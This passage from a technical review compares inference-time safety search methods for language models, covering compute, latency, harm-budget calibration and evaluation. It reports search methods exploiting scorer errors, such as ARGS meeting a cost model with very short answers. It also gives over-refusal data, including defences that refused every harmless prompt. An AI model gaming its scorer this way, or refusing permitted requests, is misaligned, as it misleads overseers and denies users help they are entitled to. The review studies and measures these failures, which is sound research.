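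Token-level search can also produce text that the base model would almost never write. A scorer whose average error is small on the base model's own responses can still make large errors on such text. In Ji and colleagues' safety-budget tests, ARGS satisfied the cost model with very short answers, which look like an example of this.

The closest direct evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares repeated sampling of whole solutions with searches that score partial ones. On two standard problem sets, the guided searches did better with few samples, but they improved more slowly as the number of samples grew and eventually did worse than repeated sampling.

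*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) offers the explanation that, at each step, the search tends to keep the partial solution that the scorer overrates most, and the risk accumulates from step to step. Beam search reduces this risk, because it takes several overrated partial solutions to displace all the good ones, but doesn't remove it. These searches choose between steps of a solution rather than single tokens, so the evidence applies most directly to block search.

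Token-level methods probably differ a lot in how much they exploit the scorer's errors. Greedy ARGS is prone to exploiting them because it always picks the token with the highest combined score. Value-filtered decoding still lets through harmful tokens that the scorer overrates, but it doesn't favour the most overrated ones unless it uses its fallback.

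## What each method costs in compute, delay and access

Each additional score takes computation and gives the search another chance to select text that the scorer has rated too highly. Token-level search scores many more pieces of text than best-of-n but generates much less text. Which method takes more computation depends mostly on how the software runs the scorer.

Suppose a response has 500 tokens and the search considers ten candidates. Best-of-10 generates 5,000 tokens, and the scorer reads all 5,000. Token-level search generates only 500, because one pass of the base model gives the probabilities of all ten candidates for the next token. The scorer then rates ten extensions at each of 500 steps, which is 5,000 again. If it can reuse its earlier work on the prefix, each extension costs one new token. If it rereads the prefix every time, it processes

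$$10 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 500) = 10 \times \frac{500 \times 501}{2} = 1{,}252{,}500$$

tokens, and a 200-token prompt would add another million. Block search mostly avoids this problem. With blocks of 50 tokens, a scorer that rereads everything processes only 27,500 tokens.

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. The table uses this rule to estimate the total work, in TFLOP (trillions of operations), for a base model with 8 billion parameters. The estimates exclude the work of processing the prompt.

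| Method | Scorer with 1 billion parameters | Scorer with 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 90 | 160 |
| Block search, scorer rereads the prefix | 135 | 520 |
| Token-level search, scorer reuses its work | 18 | 88 |
| Token-level search, scorer rereads the prefix | 2,513 | 20,048 |
| Token-level search, one scorer call per step | 9 | 16 |

With a small scorer, token-level search can be five times cheaper than best-of-10 or 28 times more expensive.

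### Caching and batching

The reuse depends on a key–value cache. For each token, a language model computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. If the software stores them, the model only has to process new tokens. Base models nearly always run with this cache. A scorer built on a language model can use one too, with all ten candidates sharing the stored prefix.

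Some scorers can reuse less of their earlier computation. The Llama Guard 3 prompt printed by Lin and Zhang places some instructions after the response, so the scorer has to process a few dozen instruction tokens again for every candidate. A scorer that uses a different tokenizer from the base model has a similar problem, because adding a few letters can change how it tokenizes the letters before them.

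The cache also takes up memory on the graphics processor (GPU), which limits how many responses the software can generate at once. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GPU with 80 gigabytes could fit 120 responses, so generating 480 on it took four batches and four times as long.

Sampling extra responses in the same batch adds little delay. To produce one token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single response. Once it has read the weights, it can use them for many responses, so parallel sampling uses computing capacity that would otherwise be idle. Still, in timings from *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), going from 4 to 16 parallel samples made each step take 1.6 times as long with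 a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 times as long with a 14-billion-parameter one.

Sequential checks add delay at every token because the base model has to wait for the scorer before it continues. If the base model takes 20 milliseconds per token and the scorer takes 10 milliseconds to rate a batch of ten extensions, a 500-token response takes 15 seconds instead of 10. Best-of-10 might take only slightly more than 10 seconds, despite doing more arithmetic, because it scores the complete responses once at the end.

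Lin and Zhang timed several methods on 100 HH-RLHF prompts, with responses of up to 150 tokens. ARGS took 212 minutes with 25 candidates per token, and best-of-64 took 201 minutes. CARDS, the fastest, needed almost a minute per response. These are research programs on a single GPU, and a commercial system would be much faster, but the comparison suggests that a token-level search can take as long as sampling dozens of complete responses.

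### When best-of-n beats tree search

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well several search methods prevented harm when each had a compute budget equal to the average used by best-of-32. The base model was Llama 3 8B, and the scorer was the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. The prompts were harmful requests whose answers had to begin by complying.

| Method | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals |
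|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.897 | 0.660 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.794 | 0.435 |
| Beam search | 0.758 | 0.415 |
| Best-of-n | 0.582 | 0.285 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.409 | 0.175 |

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial responses and uses trial continuations to decide which branches to extend. It and beam search do well on reasoning problems, but here both did clearly worse than best-of-n. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the number of scorer calls. Best-of-n calls the scorer once per response, while the other two call it repeatedly as the response grows. When beam search considered four continuations of each prefix instead of two, attack success fell from 0.781 to 0.562, but computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Qiu and colleagues add that reasoning methods can often take a majority vote among final answers, which doesn't work for open-ended responses.

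Despite this result, searching partial responses isn't always wasteful. AdaSearch beat best-of-30 with the same amount of generated text, though it scored each candidate only once per 32-token block. The exponential advantage of token-level search in theory also still holds, because the theory assumes a good value function and counts search steps rather than the compute a large scorer uses.

### Rating every next token in one call

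SAFFRON-1 is a beam search that needs fewer scorer calls. Like FaRMA's, its scorer takes only the prefix as input and rates every token in the vocabulary in one call. Each score estimates what an ordinary scorer would give the prefix with that token added. Comparing 50 candidate next tokens therefore takes one call instead of 50.

At each step, the base model lists its most probable next tokens for each prefix in the beam until they cover 80% of the probability. The software calls the scorer once per prefix and keeps the N extensions with the highest predicted safety.

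To train the scorer, Qiu and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 rate the prefixes of conversations in HH-RLHF, which produced 4 million scores. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to minimise

$$\big(M(s)_v - R(s,v)\big)^2$$

where s is a prefix, v is the token that actually came next, R is Llama Guard's score for the two together, and $M(s)_v$ is the new scorer's prediction for v. Each training example corrects only one number in the long list of predictions, but it needs only one score from Llama Guard. Most of the trained scorer's predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's, on a range from about −10 to 10.

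This shortcut leaves tokens that never appear in the training text, including many non-English ones, with untrained scores. The search could choose one of these tokens because of a meaninglessly high score, so SAFFRON-1 bans them all. The ban removes an obvious way to exploit the scorer, but it probably also makes the system worse at answering in languages that the training data barely covers.

SAFFRON-1 also saves storage through its cache. Prefixes in a beam search often share most of their text, so it keeps their keys and values in a prefix tree, which stores each shared stretch only once. Ten 500-token sequences that share their first 400 tokens need storage for 1,400 tokens instead of 5,000. Qiu and colleagues gave best-of-n the same cache in their efficiency comparison, so the cache alone doesn't explain SAFFRON-1's lead.

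SAFFRON-1 needs about 60 TFLOP to reduce the attack success rate to around 0.4, compared with about 190 for the best competing method. These estimates come from a tenth of the HEx-PHI prompts, or roughly 30, so the ratio is approximate. On the full set, the attack success rate fell from 0.827 with a beam width of 1 to 0.497 at 16 and 0.336 at 64, the largest width reported.

The experiments stopped every response after 32 tokens. That is long enough to see whether a response shifts back towards a refusal, but it could still become harmful later, and short outputs give little evidence of how much compute and time searching long ones would take. Qiu and colleagues tested only one base model and did not measure how often the search worsens answers to harmless prompts. The scorer also works only with models that share its tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, so a developer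 who switches to another model family may have to train a new scorer.

The scorer imitates Llama Guard's judgement of the text so far, so it is a faster classifier rather than a value function. It therefore also gives little warning of harm later in the output.

Lin and Zhang's results suggest that the ranking of methods depends on the setup. With responses of up to 256 tokens and a stronger reward model, 34.3% of attacks succeeded against best-of-64, 34.9% against a beam search over 30-token blocks, and 35.6% against CARDS. These differences are too small to matter, but CARDS took less than half as long as the other two on HH-RLHF.

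### Abandoning weak samples early

Best-of-n uses as much compute on an unpromising response as on a promising one. Speculative rejection, a method from Sun and colleagues, stops the unpromising ones partway. It makes use of the GPU memory that sits mostly empty at the start of generation, when caches are small.

The software starts far more responses than the GPU has memory to finish, perhaps 5,000. When memory is about to run out, a reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the software discards a fixed share with the lowest scores, such as the bottom half. The rest continue until memory fills up again. At the end, the software returns the finished response with the highest score.

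Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to one prompt, then checked what each had scored after its first 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result. The winner's score isn't available in advance, so a real system discards a fixed share of the responses instead.

In the best case, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach in about the same time. Part of this advantage may come from the software, because Sun and colleagues wrote efficient code for their own method but ran best-of-n with a popular library's standard generation function, which they acknowledge is inefficient for some models.

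The gain from speculative rejection was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which is closer to most deployed assistants than the untuned version is. The tuned version's shorter responses left less time for rejection. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, speculative rejection beat best-of-120 in 73.6% of comparisons using the untuned version, but in only 55.5% using the tuned version.

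Speculative rejection is also designed for very large n. A developer who wants 16 samples can usually fit them all in memory, so the software would not need to reject any. With thousands of samples, reward hacking becomes a serious concern, and Sun and colleagues tested the method on general instructions rather than safety. The method also discards responses based on partial scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident openings, the method may discard the safe response before it has become recognisably better.

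### Letting a smaller model write the candidates

Another saving is to have a small draft model write most of the candidates. In guided speculative inference, the draft model proposes n versions of the next step, such as a paragraph of a solution. The base model computes the probability of each version in a single pass, which is much faster than writing them. The software then adjusts each reward:

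$$\tilde r = r + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{draft}}(y \mid s)}$$

Here y is the proposed step, s the prefix, r the reward and π the base model. The second term penalises steps to which the draft model assigns a much higher probability than the base model does. Geuter and colleagues used a setting equivalent to β = 0.05 in this notation. With that setting, a step ten times as probable under the draft model as under the base model loses 0.115 from its reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. The software picks a step by soft best-of-n on the adjusted rewards and accepts it if its adjusted reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the base model generates n versions of the step.

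This method completed up to 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-n using the base model for every step, and it cut the total time by up to 28%. The reduction in total time is smaller because 51% more steps per second cuts the time per step by only about 34%, and the method tended to use a few more steps per problem. The software accepted 77% to 92% of the draft model's steps. The 7-billion-parameter reward model took up a significant part of the running time, so a smaller one would probably increase the savings.

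Geuter and colleagues prove that, without the fallback to the base model, the method approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. Their bound is far too loose to be useful here, because at their own settings it requires around $10^{17}$ samples per step, and they used at most 256. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from their experiments on mathematics and science questions. A safety version would also need a draft model that often proposes safe text, and small models may be worse at this.

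### Intervening only where the model is uncertain

Most tokens in a response offer no real choice. After "hot and cold running", nearly any model will write "water", and scoring ten alternatives is a waste. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, use the scorer only where the base model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\, \log \pi(v \mid s)$$

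Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 2.3 for ten. If entropy exceeds a threshold, usually about 1, the software reweights the ten most probable tokens using a value model. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

If the software intervenes at 20% of the tokens in a 500-token response, it scores 1,000 extensions instead of 5,000. The value model also has to process the other 400 tokens to keep its cache current, but it can process them in groups.

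Hu and colleagues found that steering about 20% of tokens usually matched best-of-8 on average reward while using roughly a quarter of the computation. Safety prompts needed more frequent steering than general ones, because harmful requests left the models more uncertain.

| Base model | No steering | Every token | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
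| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |

Leaving most tokens unsteered barely lowered the quality score, though that score doesn't measure how often responses are harmful. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the Llama model scored 9.04, so steering was a poor substitute for training in that case.

Sparse steering can also improve the samples that best-of-n chooses from. At matched quality, the combination was 5.5 to 18.9 times faster than best-of-n alone and used about twice the memory. These speedups may not hold on a busy server, because the test used a batch size of one. If that means the software generated samples one after another, best-of-n lost the benefit of parallel sampling.

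GGRO, Lin and Zhang's gradient-based method, also uses entropy to decide when to intervene. It was about 25% slower than best-of-64 on the short HH-RLHF responses but 3.5 to 4 times faster on long reasoning answers. However, Lin and Zhang measured that speedup with an entropy threshold of 2.0 and used 1.5 for the safety tests. On 100 harmful prompts, raising the threshold to 2.0 increased attack success from 26% to 38%.

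Entropy is also an imperfect sign of danger because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a token can have serious consequences even when the model is confident about it. For example, a model that confidently recommends a second drain cleaner would not trigger the check.

### How soon the user can start reading

If a model generates 50 tokens per second, the user of a best-of-n system waits at least 10 seconds for a 500-token answer, because every candidate has to finish first. Block search can show its first 50 tokens after about a second, plus the scoring time. Token-level reweighting can show the first token almost immediately, even if the complete answer takes longer than it would with best-of-n.

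A system can stream text only once that text is final. Beam search can release only the text that all its surviving prefixes share, and a method that deletes tokens must hold back any it might still delete.

Monitors, which check a response without searching for alternatives, can avoid some of the delay. *SentGuard* (2026) describes one that checks each finished sentence while the base model writes the next, and shows the user only sentences that have passed. A 500-token response with 25-token sentences needs 20 checks, compared with 500 if every token were checked. Checking and writing can overlap because the check affects what the model writes only if a sentence fails. They can't overlap as easily in a search, because the base model can't continue until a candidate has been chosen. The monitor in *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before releasing it, and keeps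 the delay small by training only 16 million parameters.

### What access each method needs

The cheapest method on paper is no use to a developer whose model provider doesn't supply the necessary information.

| Method | Needed from the base model | Needed from the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished text | A score for finished text |
| Block search | Continuations of a chosen prefix | A score for unfinished text |
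| ARGS | Next-token probabilities | A score for each extension |
| SAFFRON-1 | Next-token probabilities | Scores for the whole vocabulary, with the same tokenizer |
| Guided speculative inference | Probabilities of text another model wrote | A score for each unfinished step |
| GGRO | Next-token probabilities | Gradients, and so the scorer's weights |
| Value-filtered decoding | Hidden states | A small network trained on that model's hidden states |

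Scoring with hidden states can take very little compute, because the base model has already done most of the computation. *Kelp* describes monitors that, for this reason, reuse these states and run alongside generation. However, a network trained on one model's hidden states generally has to be retrained for another.

A scorer that reads only text, such as the forecaster in *Predict, Don't React*, is easier to move between models. The forecaster is trained on sampled continuations to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are. In one test, it stopped harmful responses on time in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard. Because it predicts harm in text that hasn't been generated yet, this kind of scorer should also suit block search, but the test measured only whether it could stop a response.

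All these methods also require control over the software that runs the model. Qiu and colleagues point out that search can protect only closed models, since anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the search.

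## Weighing harm avoided against helpfulness lost

Once a developer knows which methods are affordable, the next decision is how much helpfulness to give up for less harm. Most search methods need a single number for each candidate, so developers often subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward:

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)$$

Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and λ is the penalty, or how much reward one unit of cost cancels. The table applies three penalties to the sink question, using the earlier rewards and invented costs. Costs are positive for unsafe outputs and negative for safe ones.

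| Advice | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain cleaner, then a second brand on top | 2.1 | 3 | 1.95 | 0.6 | −3.9 |
| Plunger and hot water | 1.6 | −2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Call a plumber | 0.3 | −3 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 6.3 |

Best-of-n picks the toxic mixture when the penalty is smallest and the referral to a plumber when it is largest, although the plunger answer is already safe. It picks the plunger answer for any λ between 0.1 and 1.3, but that range applies only to this prompt and these scorers. If the cost model's scores were twice as large, λ would have to be half as large to give the same choices.

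### From a harm budget to a penalty

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, propose that the developer choose a harm budget and calculate λ from it. Their method, LARA, borrows its objective from *Safe RLHF*. It looks for the distribution q over responses that solves

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

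where τ is the budget and the averages run over prompts as well as responses.

The standard technique for such a problem is to replace the limit with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. The constraint becomes an extra term in the objective, −λ(E[c] − τ). For any fixed λ, this is the familiar KL-penalised problem with r − λc as the reward, so the solution is again a tilted distribution:

$$q_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

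Substituting this solution into the objective leaves a function of λ alone, and the right λ is the one that minimises it:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)] + \lambda\tau, \qquad g'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[c(x,y)]$$

The slope g′ is the budget minus the expected cost, so it reaches zero where the expected cost equals the budget. The second derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by β, which is never negative, so raising λ never raises the expected cost. Binary search can therefore find the right λ. If the expected cost at a trial value is over budget, the right λ is larger, and otherwise it is smaller. If λ = 0 meets the budget, no penalty is needed.

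The software can estimate the expected cost without sampling from q. It draws K responses per calibration prompt from the base model, scores each for reward and cost, and computes a weighted average:

$$\hat c_\lambda(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\, e^{(r_k - \lambda c_k)/\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{(r_k - \lambda c_k)/\beta}}$$

It then averages over prompts. Trying another λ changes only the weights, so it takes no new text.

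Suppose the three sink answers are equally likely under the base model and β is 1. The expected cost is 0.73 at λ = 0 and −1.86 at λ = 0.5. For a budget of −1, the search next tries λ = 0.25, where the expected cost is −0.90, slightly over budget. It eventually settles near λ = 0.27.

Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. Because real prompts may differ from these, the researchers recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and kept the 97.5th percentile, which took about two minutes. They also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it is very loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β at 1 and λ at most 1, their bound on the error in expected cost from using 20 responses per prompt exceeds 300, although two costs can differ by at most 2.

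The practical evidence is better. For Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20, the calibrated penalty met every budget that was achievable.

| Budget | Calibrated λ | Average cost of the selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

λ also measures what a tighter budget costs. In the idealised problem, lowering the budget by 0.1 reduces the objective (reward minus the KL penalty) by about 0.1 × λ, which is 0.06 at a budget of −4 and 1.7 at −4.5. A sudden jump in λ therefore warns the developer that the base model has little safer text left to offer.

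LARA doesn't help developers choose the budget. Chittepu and colleagues set it at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two starting models had different average costs. They describe training the cost model on preference pairs, which alone don't fix a zero point for its scores, so a budget of −4 doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm. A developer would have to read and label responses at several budgets to choose one.

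### Why the calculation fits whole responses

The derivation uses scores of complete responses and a distribution over complete responses. For a method that samples from q, λ is therefore exactly the penalty at which the expected cost meets the budget, apart from estimation error.

Chittepu and colleagues extend this interpretation to best-of-n, which only approximates q. Best-of-n has no β, and the number of samples determines how strongly it selects. They advise drawing at least as many samples as in calibration, because with fewer samples best-of-n selects less strongly and may exceed the budget.

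For token-level methods, the penalty is only a heuristic. ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding only approximate the next-token probabilities that q implies, so the average cost of their responses can be above or below the budget. Changing λ can also change the size of the score differences, and therefore how strongly these methods steer. A developer could instead run the token-level method at several values of λ and measure the cost of the finished responses. This requires generating new responses for each value, and the cost is not guaranteed to fall steadily as λ rises.

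### What an average budget permits

In the sink example, with a budget of −1, which is on the safe side of zero, the tilted distribution at λ = 0.27 still returns the toxic mixture 24% of the time because the low costs of the other two answers offset it. Costs can also offset each other across prompts. With a budget of −4, one response in ten could have a cost of 6 if the rest averaged −5.1.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) documents this problem in reinforcement learning outside language models. One agent's average cost was within budget, but the worst 10% of its episodes averaged above it. A developer can calculate the same figure for a search method by sorting the selected responses by cost and averaging the worst tenth.

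*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a stricter training rule, under which the new model should be no more likely than the old one to exceed any given level of harm. The rule can't rank every pair of models, for example when one produces fewer mild harms but more severe ones. For search, a simpler protection is constrained best-of-n that ranks candidates by the combined score, though it remains open to safety hacking.

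### Best-of-n against three token-level methods

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on general instructions to make base models. They compared best-of-20 with ARGS, PARGS and the CD-Q version of controlled decoding, all using the combined score. They also fine-tuned models with *Safe RLHF*'s method and with SafeDPO, which builds safety labels into DPO's preference pairs. They scored the responses with published reward and cost models, using 1,024 BeaverTails prompts for Llama and 256 prompts for Qwen. The Qwen comparison left out PARGS.

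On Llama, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ of 0.6 had the best tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness of any inference-time method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Without a penalty, its responses were highly harmful, and raising λ from 0.6 to 2 made them less helpful and only slightly safer. The three token-level methods were all more harmless but less helpful than the base model, with CD-Q the most harmless. *Safe RLHF* fine-tuning had the best tradeoff overall.

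This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of search under a common harm penalty, but the methods used different amounts of compute. Best-of-20 generated twenty responses, while CD-Q generated one and scored all the possible next tokens in a single pass of its value function. The token-level methods also used only one steering weight, so they might have lost less helpfulness with gentler steering.

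### When the judges disagree

Chittepu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. *Safe RLHF* still came first, best-of-20 was comparable to SafeDPO, and CD-Q did much better than before. But the penalty now made little difference. Best-of-20's ratings for both qualities changed little across λ = 0, 0.6 and 2, although its harm scores from the cost model had differed greatly.

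Across all methods and penalties, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues infer that both GPT-4o-mini ratings reflect a single general impression, and they recommend using the reward and cost models to judge the tradeoff.

They may be right, but a low correlation doesn't show that a judge is accurate. The published models come from the same research group as the BeaverTails data that trained the scorers, so they may share the scorers' mistakes. In that case, the penalty could lower the measured cost more than it reduces real harm. Human labels on a sample of the responses would help settle the question.

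*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also found disagreement among six language models that rated the same responses. The judges were fairly consistent on violence and crime but not on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe and the other five did not.

Simple agreement rates can hide such problems, because a judge that calls nearly everything safe will agree with itself whatever it reads. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the advice into five languages, the safety verdicts of one judge, Command-A, agreed 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

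### Quality costs in the detoxification studies

Researchers met similar problems in 2020 and 2021 when trying to stop language models from producing insults and slurs. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) generated up to four samples and returned the first that a toxicity classifier rated clean, or the least toxic if none passed. For toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts fell from 87% to 31%, according to a different classifier.

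Human raters confirmed that toxicity fell, but after the strongest interventions they judged most of the text that still scored high for toxicity harmless. In one model trained on filtered text, 30% of the outputs that the second classifier flagged contained the word "gay". Both classifiers were trained on online comments, so evaluating with a separate one did not ensure different errors.

The usual measure of language quality could also miss the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's outputs, it can raise the loss per token (how badly the model predicts real text) by at most

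$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

for a text of n tokens. A filter that rejects 90% of 100-token responses raises it by at most 0.023, even if it rejects every response about women.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a larger effect with methods that steer generation. One of these, PPLM, multiplied perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger steering with another method, GeDi, widened the gap between White-aligned and African-American English. Human raters also found text from most methods less fluent, including the method that only selects the least toxic of ten samples from the unmodified base model. Part of the decline probably occurred because the classifiers were trained on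 comments but applied to tweets.

### Over-refusal under newer defences

With chat models, the most visible loss of helpfulness is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured it for their own method, AdaCD, and for speculative safety-aware decoding (SSD), which combines a small safety-trained model's token choices with the base model's. The figures are average refusal rates over three sets of harmless prompts and three of harmful ones.

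| Base model | Harmless: no defence | Harmless: SSD | Harmless: AdaCD | Harmful: no defence | Harmful: SSD | Harmful: AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32.6% | 72.0% | 16.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 41.2% | 40.9% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 16.2% | 7.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

On Llama3, SSD more than doubled the rate at which the model refused harmless prompts, while raising its refusal rate for harmful ones by less than one percentage point. SSD made little difference on the other two models, for which Qi and colleagues had to train the small safety model themselves. All three base models already refused over 99% of the harmful requests, so the test is much better at measuring the helpfulness lost with SSD than the harm avoided.

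AdaCD runs the base model with and without the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" and uses the difference to identify tokens that lead to refusals. For the first few tokens, it favours those tokens if the model was already inclined to refuse, and suppresses them otherwise. Always favouring them made the model refuse 48.0% of harmless prompts on average, and always suppressing them lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 97.5%. The adaptive version refused 19.2% of harmless prompts and 99.6% of harmful ones.

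The survey *SoK* (2026) tested SafeDecoding on XSTest and found that the loss of helpfulness also varies between models. With the defence, Qwen3.5-4B refused 15.6% of harmless prompts, up from 2.4%, and its combined score for relevance, quality and helpfulness fell from 76.4% to 57.1%. Its reasoning also shrank from about 1,020 tokens per response to 11, which may explain much of the lost quality. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell slightly and the score barely changed. Two other defences in the survey reduced harm to zero but also refused every harmless prompt.

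### A test protocol

A fair test compares the chosen method with the unmodified base model and with best-of-n at equal compute, including the compute used for scoring, and reports latency separately. Each method has a setting that controls its strength, such as λ, β or a threshold. A fair test also varies this setting and compares the resulting curves of harm against helpfulness, because a method tested at a single setting can look safer when it is only stricter.

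The judge must be independent of the scorer, preferably trained on different data. It should rate harm and helpfulness in separate passes, so that one rating is less likely to influence the other. People should label a few hundred responses, including those on which two automatic judges disagree, and the tester should report agreement corrected for chance. The tester should also report abstentions in a separate column.

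A test of harm avoided needs jailbreak attempts as well as direct harmful requests. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an undefended Qwen2.5-7B resisted 99.6% of plain AdvBench requests but only 31% of jailbreak attempts on average. The rate ranged from 6% to 94% across seven kinds of attack, so the test needs several kinds, including some designed against the search method itself.

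The harmless prompts should include both everyday questions and questions that merely look dangerous. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences that check or rewrite prompts and responses, and found more over-refusal on XSTest than on ordinary user questions. Over-refusal can go undetected on standard ability tests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of models that generate text by diffusion, two defences refused under 1% of science, maths and coding questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 points.

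*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) adds harmless content in the form of an attack, which testers usually leave out. If attackers encode their requests, for example, the test should include harmless requests encoded the same way. Otherwise, a defence that rejects everything encoded looks perfect.

A safety method can make a model less helpful even when it doesn't cause a refusal. Zhao and colleagues observe that methods which detect harm and stop tend to refuse too much, while methods which steer generation tend to refuse less but produce worse answers. Testers should count both partial and full refusals, and have people or an independent judge compare the remaining answers with the base model's for accuracy and fluency. For methods that can leave a response unchanged, it is also worth measuring how often they intervene unnecessarily.

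Testers need to check response length because a method can lower its total cost by stopping early, as ARGS did in the safety-budget tests. To measure diversity, they can run the complete system and the base model ten times each on the same prompt and count the substantially different answers from each. Breaking results down by topic, dialect and language would reveal the kind of damage that Welbl and colleagues found despite good averages.

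Finally, the test needs enough prompts to measure low harm rates. If 5% of responses to 200 independent prompts are harmful, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 4% could easily be chance. Even if none of the responses to 300 prompts are harmful, the true rate could still be about 1%.
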